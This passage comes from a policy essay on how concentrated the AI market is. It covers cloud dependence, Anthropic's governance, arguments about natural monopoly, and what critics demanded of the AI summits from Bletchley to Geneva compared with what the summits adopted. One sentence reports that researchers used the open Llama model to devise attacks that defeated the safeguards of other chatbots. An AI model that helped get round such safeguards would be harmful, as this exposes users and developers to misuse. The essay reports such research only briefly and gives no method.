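A business that switches to an open-weight model no longer depends on a single developer, but it still needs computing power to run the model, which it will often rent from one of the same three companies. Progress in open-weight models therefore weakens AI Now's argument about the models more than its argument about the cloud.

### Votes and computing power

Critics often treat the leading AI developers as extensions of Big Tech. In 2025 the AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* listed the key players as Microsoft, Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, OpenAI "backed by Microsoft" and Anthropic "backed by Amazon and Google". Backing need not mean control, but AI Now also described the independent developers as "propped up" by Big Tech. Von Thun and Hanley had earlier made the stronger claim that Microsoft's stake gave it an unparalleled ability to shape OpenAI's strategy and daily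 decisions.

Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public is a good test of the claim about control. Fortune described the arrangements in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. A trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic's stock. On almost everything else, a single share that the seven co-founders hold through a company carries 50.1 per cent of the vote. Amazon and Google therefore cannot control Anthropic through votes, however much they have invested, but people worried about concentrated power may still object to control by seven founders and a few trustees.

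A developer can depend heavily on a supplier that has no voting rights in it. A cloud company that provides most of a developer's computing power could raise prices or give scarce capacity to someone else, even without a seat on the board. According to AI Now, in 2025 Microsoft was still taking 20 per cent of OpenAI's revenue, had access to its intellectual property, and was the only company from which businesses could get OpenAI's models through the cloud.

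Those ties seem to be loosening. AI Now described a shift from exclusive partnerships to "mutual dependence", and OpenAI had begun a large data-centre project with Oracle. According to a timeline in KubeDojo's *The Monopoly*, an online textbook chapter, OpenAI and Microsoft moved in April 2026 from exclusive terms towards treating Microsoft as the primary partner. Anthropic has had arrangements with both Amazon and Google, which gives it some room to bargain. In the third quarter of 2026 it entered Synergy's list of the ten largest cloud infrastructure companies, although that list ranks companies by sales and does not show whose machines Anthropic uses. The critics' claim is still stronger when it is about dependence on computing power, but some developers remain more dependent than others.

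### If the best models are a natural monopoly

Vipra and Korinek argued that the market for leading AI models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one producer can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. This could make it hard for competition policy to disperse this power. Training a leading model costs a great deal (more than $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, by one estimate), while each answer costs very little, so the average cost per answer keeps falling as the model produces more of them. A single model can also serve many industries, and companies that each train a similar one duplicate the expense.

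Breaking up a leading developer could therefore leave several weaker ones with higher costs. Vipra and Korinek treated break-ups as a last resort. They wanted regulators to keep the market open to newcomers, especially by watching exclusive deals and mergers between developers and their suppliers or customers. They also proposed regulating the leading developers somewhat like utilities, with standards for price, quality, access and safety. The Brookings Institution, which published the paper, receives money from Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon, but those donors are unlikely to have chosen these proposals.

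No single winner has emerged so far. There are four substantial providers of closed models, according to Interconnects. Vipra and Korinek had allowed that the market might be large enough to support several producers, and they correctly expected fierce competition among models that trail the leaders.

Kak would presumably object to an earlier step in this reasoning. Training costs so much because the industry has chosen to improve models by making them larger, and AI Now argues that this choice suits the firms that already own the data and computing power. AI Now's argument has some merit, but there was also a technical reason for the choice. Vipra and Korinek cite research showing that performance improves predictably as developers use more computing power, so a company with no market to protect might well have made the same choice.

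Both sides support utility-style rules. Vipra and Korinek would apply them to the leading AI models, while the Open Markets Institute would apply them to the cloud computing that the models run on. Based on figures for 2026, the cloud seems the better place to start, because rivals are only months behind the best models, while the three largest cloud companies still hold two-thirds of their market.

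### Whether more competition would make AI less safe

Some people who worry about catastrophic risk would prefer fewer AI developers. Companies in close competition may spend less on safety research and release models sooner, and regulators can watch three companies more easily than thirty. Open models can also help attackers. Vipra and Korinek describe how researchers used Meta's downloadable Llama model to devise attacks that also defeated the safeguards of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. Anti-monopoly groups that favour open models need an answer to this problem, and the Open Markets Institute's recommendations on competition do not offer one.

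Vipra and Korinek also argued, conversely, that concentration can make AI less safe. A few very profitable firms can pay for faster development than many smaller ones could, they have more money to lobby against safety rules, and a fault in a model that everyone uses does more damage. They concluded that both extremes are risky. They reasoned from incentives and did not measure how the number of competitors affects safety.

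AI development has been fast even with few leading developers. Raschka's dates imply that Anthropic released three versions of Claude Fable, its most capable public model, within about six months. Ten more rivals might make development even faster, but there seems to be little reason to expect a small group to be patient.

In her reply at Bletchley, Kak called the companies' voluntary agreement on testing fragile until lawmakers put it into regulation, and asked why a developer would change a product in ways that hurt its profits. Her objection applies to a monopolist as much as to a company with many competitors. Binding rules would also reduce the advantage a company gains by cutting corners.

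Competition law and safety could conflict if developers agreed among themselves to slow down, since regulators might treat the agreement as a cartel. Vipra and Korinek suggested that competition authorities say in advance which safety agreements they would allow.

### Safety rules that protect large firms

Pouget (2024), in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, reports that a commission on AI appointed by the French government dismissed most talk of extreme risk as hype. In Pouget's account, the commission also suggested that such talk justifies barriers to entry that would leave AI in the hands of the companies that already dominate it. The person who led the commission's report was also responsible for organising the Paris summit.

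The commission's main example was an American order that made providers of computing power tell the US government when foreigners trained powerful models. The commission saw this as a way to slow foreign competitors and reinforce American domination. But the US had imposed reporting requirements on its own AI companies too, as Pouget notes, which makes the example less convincing. France also had an interest as the home of Mistral, a start-up then worth $2 billion. It had nearly stopped the EU's AI Act from passing while trying to weaken the act's rules for powerful models.

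The economic point had also come up at the events before Bletchley. It holds even if the French motives were mixed, because the cost of complying with a rule is largely fixed. Vipra and Korinek noted that the heads of Google and OpenAI had both asked for more regulation, and that their companies would find it easier to comply than newcomers would, "no matter what the intentions are".

The companies' own lobbying is the best evidence against the claim that safety rules mainly protect the leading developers. According to the same paper, Google and Microsoft pressed the EU to regulate businesses that use general-purpose models instead of those that develop them. If rules on developers mainly protected these two companies, they would have had good reason to welcome them. AI Now also complains that the industry has presented regulation as the enemy of innovation and that governments have forgotten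 how regulation can help competition.

Kak and the French commission both objected to the power of a few American companies, but Kak wanted enforceable safety rules and the commission feared them. Applying the rules only to the largest developers could settle some of this disagreement, because newcomers would avoid most of the expense of complying. Regulators would then need another way to deal with a small company that built a dangerous model.

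## What critics asked of later summits and what the summits adopted

Kak ended her speech at Bletchley with the hope that the next two summits, in Korea and France, would take place in "a very different room", with more of the people AI affects, and would be "designed to contest, rather than reinforce, concentration of power". Later hosts partly met the first request. The clearest response to the second is a phrase in the statement that governments adopted in Paris.

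### Voluntary commitments at Seoul

The main result of the Seoul summit in May 2024 was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which sixteen AI firms voluntarily promised, among other things, not to develop or deploy a system whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. Governments signed separate texts, including a declaration in which ten countries and the EU promised to "actively" involve a wide range of groups in discussions about AI. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review* mentions no measure on competition in any of these agreements.

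What critics wanted from Seoul is less well documented than what they wanted from Bletchley or Paris, and the best source is a set of remarks individuals made to Computer Weekly. Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute said that the lack of union and civil society voices at Bletchley had "not necessarily been remedied", and that these groups also had little part in running the new AI safety institutes. Adam Cantwell-Corn of Connected by Data, one of the organisations behind the 2023 letter, was happier with the agenda, which he thought had moved towards known harms. He saw an £8.5 million British research programme on "systemic" safety, meaning the effects of AI on society as a whole, as a chance to study market concentration. The UK government gave deepfakes and cyber attacks as examples of what the money might cover.

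Cantwell-Corn was much harsher about the companies' commitments, calling them a form of regulatory capture because powerful industries have long offered to regulate themselves to put off binding rules. Davies wanted governments to give regulators the power to keep AI products off the market before negotiating any further. A drug company has to satisfy a regulator with that power, he argued, whereas an AI company negotiating voluntary terms "can simply decide to walk away". Ima Bello of the Future of Life Institute also saw an element of capture in the commitments, although she praised the summits as the only international forum where AI safety dominates the agenda.

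Davies's argument about bargaining power is convincing, but it does not establish capture in Wei and colleagues' stricter sense. That would require evidence that a government dropped or delayed a law because of the Seoul promises, and none of the three named such a case.

### Three sets of demands for Paris

France organised the February 2025 summit around public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. This agenda strengthened the critics' case, because anti-monopoly groups could now argue that the summit could not achieve its official aim without action on market power.

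Two weeks before the summit, Max von Thun and Michelle Nie of the Open Markets Institute argued in *The Paris AI Action Summit* that the summit would fail to align AI with the public interest unless it tackled Big Tech's dominance of the AI market and its "creeping capture" of AI policy. They wanted governments to stop treating the companies as benevolent experts, and cited the companies' part in working groups on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and in advising on France's national strategy. They also claimed that Big Tech had actual or de facto control of most leading developers, including Anthropic and Mistral. This claim is overstated for Anthropic, given who holds voting power there.

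Renaissance Numérique's *Global AI governance* (2025), an appeal that the French think tank published on 5 February, was about participation alone. It began with more than 40 signatories, and the list came to include the heads of AlgorithmWatch and Connected by Data, the director of Wikimedia France, and a co-founder of Pause IA, which campaigns against the race to build more powerful AI. They complained that, days before the summit, nobody knew which civil society groups the organisers would invite or what part they would play. They asked for three measures:

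- open and public procedures for choosing civil society representatives, with places for less established groups;
- a duty on those who consult civil society to explain what they did with its contributions;
- dedicated funding, since many of these groups have very little money.

These requests are more practical than the 2023 letter's call for an "equal seat at the table". A duty to respond would let outsiders check whether a consultation had changed anything, which was unclear for the UK's 24 events before Bletchley. The appeal does not mention competition or monopoly.

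Kak and Sarah Myers West attended the summit as delegates and issued a statement from Paris. They supported the French effort to build open, public-interest AI but thought it would fail without an "equally robust commitment to highlighting the major distortions" in a market rigged in favour of a few companies. They also wanted workers to have a decisive say in whether and how employers use AI. Kak and Myers West thought the important decisions were being made away from the summit, in private conversations between companies and the governments courting them, and that a popular agenda for AI would grow better outside the summit than within it. Their request to governments on market power was modest, since it called for highlighting distortions rather than correcting them.

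### The clause on market concentration

The third of the Paris statement's six priorities is to make innovation in AI thrive by "enabling conditions for its development and avoiding market concentration ...". Innovation is presumably what would drive the recovery, though the phrase could be read as referring to market concentration.

This is the only reference to market power in the statement. It names no company or market and does not specify how much concentration is too much. The statement lists three measures for delivering the priorities: a platform to support public-interest AI, work on AI and energy, and a network of observatories to study the effects on jobs. None of them is about competition. The statement does not require any authority to report on concentration, and it sets no deadlines. It adopted none of Renaissance Numérique's three measures, though participants recognised "the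 need for inclusive multistakeholder dialogues".

The public-interest platform could help indirectly by giving smaller developers data and computing power they would otherwise have to get from the largest firms. The main vehicle seems to be Current AI, a foundation that President Emmanuel Macron launched at the summit with the backing of several governments and charities. But Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* reports that the foundation's "core partners" include Google. Nyalleng Moorosi, a former Google researcher, warned that a public AI project might still rent its computing power from private companies and become locked into their contracts.

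The US and the UK, the two governments best known for hosting or regulating AI developers outside the EU and China, did not sign the statement. The version published by the Prime Minister of Canada lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories. The US absence matters more for market power because Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia are all American, and a US court or regulator has far more scope to break one of them up than any signatory does.

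There is no good evidence that the clause on concentration deterred either government from signing. A spokesperson for the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, said only that the UK signs what is in its national interest. JD Vance, the US vice-president, complained in Paris of "excessive regulation", but he also accused large companies of wanting safety rules that would keep out new competitors. In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green pointed out that Vance had once called for Google to be broken up and that the statement he would not sign addressed the same problem. They doubted that the administration was serious about it, because the new head of the FTC was retreating from the tough policies of the previous head, Lina Khan.

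Critics who had been in Paris gave the summit little credit for the clause. *AI Action Summit in Paris*, Müller and Spielkamp's account for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, said the summit had missed the chance to challenge Big Tech's belief that bigger AI is better. AI Accountability Lab's *Bending the arc of AI towards the public interest* welcomed the more diverse participation but described the silence on market concentration as a step backwards. Linda Griffin of Mozilla was more positive about the fringe events, where governments were not negotiating. She told Computer Weekly that she knew of no other big AI gathering where people could attack concentration so sharply.

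### Access without competition at New Delhi

A month before the New Delhi summit, the AI Now Institute published the essay in which Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues described the closed second days at earlier summits. They also thought governments could use one theme of the Indian programme, "democratizing AI resources", to challenge the concentration of data and computing power, or could settle for a "benign" promise of access: "more compute, and everyone gets an LLM".

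Governments settled for provisions on access to AI. The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, contains nothing on competition, monopoly or market concentration. Under the heading on democratising AI, participants recognised the importance of affordable resources and took note of a "voluntary and non-binding" charter. Under the heading on security, they recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", which is close to the opposite of what Davies had wanted after Seoul.

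The US and the UK endorsed this text, along with China, Russia and more than 80 others. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft circulated to member states on 10 February, had no clause on market power, so nobody removed one in the final week. Earlier versions might have included one. Governments may have given up the Paris clause to bring the US back, or India may never have proposed such a clause.

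Access to AI benefits a country with few data centres, and its government may care more about the price of AI than about how many companies sell it. But a country can have wide access and still depend heavily on large technology firms. Deshmukh and colleagues gave the example of India's digital payments system, which runs on an open protocol and was meant to reduce reliance on Big Tech. Google Pay and PhonePe, which belongs to Walmart, now dominate it.

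The Balanced Economy Project, an anti-monopoly campaign group, had similar fears about the investments that companies announced at the summit. Its *India's AI Summit* complained that market concentration had not been a central theme. It compared the deals to greenwashing and used the term "sovereign washing" for agreements that governments present as building national capability while Big Tech captures most of the value. It cited Microsoft's plan to invest $50 billion in AI across the Global South by 2030. However, it did not examine the terms of any agreement, and another $100 billion on its list came from the Indian conglomerates Reliance and Adani, which complicates the argument about foreign control.

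### Whether critics should keep attending

Deshmukh and colleagues asked, "Should we even engage?" They argued that campaigns against AI companies were strongest at national level, or locally where people were fighting a data centre, and that a summit might distract from them. Organisers were secretive, and the official ways to participate were often a formality. Voluntary agreements could also make governments appear to be making progress while companies carried on as before.

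They still saw some value in the arguments a summit provokes. The UK's emphasis on existential risk had led to a wider debate about present harms, and the French theme had given campaigners a chance to talk about competition. They chose to use the occasion without relying on the official sessions, and AI Now joined two other organisations in a series of interviews with critics of the industry, timed for the New Delhi summit. This is probably sensible for a group with a large audience, but a small union or charity that has to pay for flights and visas may reasonably decide otherwise.

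Alanoca and Okolo asked for improvements in how the Geneva summit is run. They wanted open talks that include everyone with a stake, and they wanted civil society groups to help design the agenda instead of being given last-day sessions in distant rooms. They also asked for dates that suit people from different regions, since the New Delhi summit had coincided with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, and for help with visas and costs in one of the world's most expensive cities. Although they criticised a small cluster of companies for controlling the industry, they did not ask Switzerland to put competition on the agenda.

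The Swiss government has so far done better on consultation than on market power. In April 2026, senior Swiss officials helped to run an invitation-only roundtable on the country's strategy for the summit, and the organisers also issued an open call that drew 55 written submissions. This consultation came four months before the government settled the summit's direction, whereas at Bletchley it came afterwards. La Télé's *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) reports that the event will cost about six million francs and that sponsorship is to have no influence on it. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) sets two priorities, which are to seize the opportunities of AI and to encourage its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. Competition could fit under either, but officials have not said that it will.

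### Other meetings in 2026

The dispute about access has also arisen at AI meetings outside the summit series. Critics of the G7, the group of large advanced economies, held a counter-summit on AI and inequality in Geneva in June. In July, several thousand people from more than 170 countries attended the first UN Global Dialogue on AI governance in the same city. According to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026), the Swiss minister Albert Rösti, speaking there for about forty governments, called for "genuinely multi-stakeholder" decision-making and said that the UN had to set an example. AI Now had been more supportive of this forum than of the summits. In *AI Now Co-ED Amba Kak Gives Remarks Before the UN General Assembly* (2025), Kak spoke in support of the forum's goals and of an independent scientific panel.

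The starkest figures come from an Irish government summit in Dublin in October. *At Ireland’s AI Summit, Tech Industry Dominates as Civil Society Sits Out* (Carolan, 2026) reports that representatives of companies or business groups had 37 of the 45 speaking slots, commissioners and Irish ministers had seven, and a trade unionist had one. The organisers added the unionist after Irish unions complained in July, in a ten-minute session shared with an employers' group. A panel on health had four companies and no patients or health authorities. Ireland was chairing negotiations over changes to the EU's digital laws at the time, so the speakers had an obvious interest in meeting the officials who came. The agenda was public, so anyone can repeat the count, which makes it firmer evidence than Gupta's percentages for New Delhi. But the Dublin event was not part of the summit series, so it is weak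 evidence of how the hosts of that series behave.

### The case for keeping the summits narrow

Some researchers think the early summits worked because they had a narrow focus and companies took part. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative written before the Paris summit, credited Bletchley and Seoul with the first international declaration on the safety of advanced AI, an international scientific report, new safety institutes in several countries and the companies' commitments. No other forum was dedicated to the most capable systems. Regular meetings also created deadlines, since the companies promised in Seoul to present their risk management plans in Paris. According to the memo, attention from heads of state also strengthened the safety teams inside companies.

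Velasco and colleagues also reported that the EU's code of practice had built on the summit commitments. If so, voluntary promises helped lead to regulation, which counts against Cantwell-Corn's view that they exist to prevent it. Von Thun and Nie, however, cited the same code as evidence of Big Tech's influence over policy. Which of them is right depends on whether companies made the code weaker than it would otherwise have been, which neither group examined.

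The memo warned that a broad agenda like the French one would bring in many more technology companies and draw the summits into other disputes, such as how to regulate social media. It proposed two tracks instead. Track 1, on the governance of advanced AI, would include perhaps fifteen countries, chosen by criteria such as their AI capabilities, and the EU. Leading AI companies would also take part, possibly as observers. Track 2 would bring together a wider range of countries and participants to examine how AI can serve the public interest. The Track 1 governments would set their own agenda and choose future hosts, and the memo recommended concentrating political declarations on that track.

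Two of the thirty co-authors, including one of the nine main authors, worked at Google DeepMind, which would presumably qualify for Track 1. This is a conflict of interest, but it does not discredit the proposal. Most of the others worked at universities and research institutes, and they included Bello, who had seen an element of regulatory capture in the Seoul promises. According to the memo, authorship does not imply agreement with every recommendation.

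Critics would probably answer that the plan makes the closed second day at earlier summits permanent. Companies would sit with the governments that take the main decisions, while most civil society groups discussed the public interest in the other track. Market power would have no obvious place on the core agenda. Companies would also gain seats by being among the leaders, so the plan would reward the concentration that Kak wanted the summits to contest. A partial reply is that governments, not companies, would decide the Track 1 agenda. The memo also proposes a small permanent staff, which could follow up on promises between summits. Hickok and colleagues found that nobody was doing this.

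The results in Paris give some support to Velasco and colleagues. The broader Paris summit produced a phrase about concentration but no measures to support it, while the narrower Seoul summit had secured specific promises that outsiders could check. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the American think tank CSIS, also judged that the larger attendance had made consensus much harder. Hosts could still keep the core track focused on advanced AI while giving unions, rights groups and independent researchers observer seats on the same terms as the companies.

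### Competition authorities or summits

The anti-monopoly groups address most of their detailed proposals to national and European authorities. In *It's Not Too Late to Stop the Monopolization of AI*, Von Thun and Hanley wrote that regulators already have many of the tools they need. Open Markets Institute's *Engineering the Cloud Commons* repeats the institute's call to separate cloud computing from the largest platforms and proposes a dedicated cloud regulator. AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* suggests, among other measures, that US federal policymakers bar cloud companies from selling AI models. A summit cannot carry out these proposals because it has no power to demand a company's documents, block a merger or order a sale, and its declarations are not binding.

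Competition authorities clearly have powers better suited to the task, but they may not use them. The Balanced Economy Project and its allies said that the EU had made "a serious error" in clearing Google's purchase of Wiz, a cloud security company. An authority outside the US may also hesitate to act against an American firm if it expects the US government to retaliate, and smaller countries may lack the staff to investigate such a firm.

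A summit could help with those problems if governments used it to agree on specific actions. They could share evidence on cloud contracts, for instance, or have their competition authorities report to the next summit on exclusive deals between cloud companies and AI developers. The Seoul commitments worked in much this way, with companies promising to bring their plans to Paris. Such actions would be easier to check than "avoiding market concentration", and governments would not first have to agree on whether to break up any companies.
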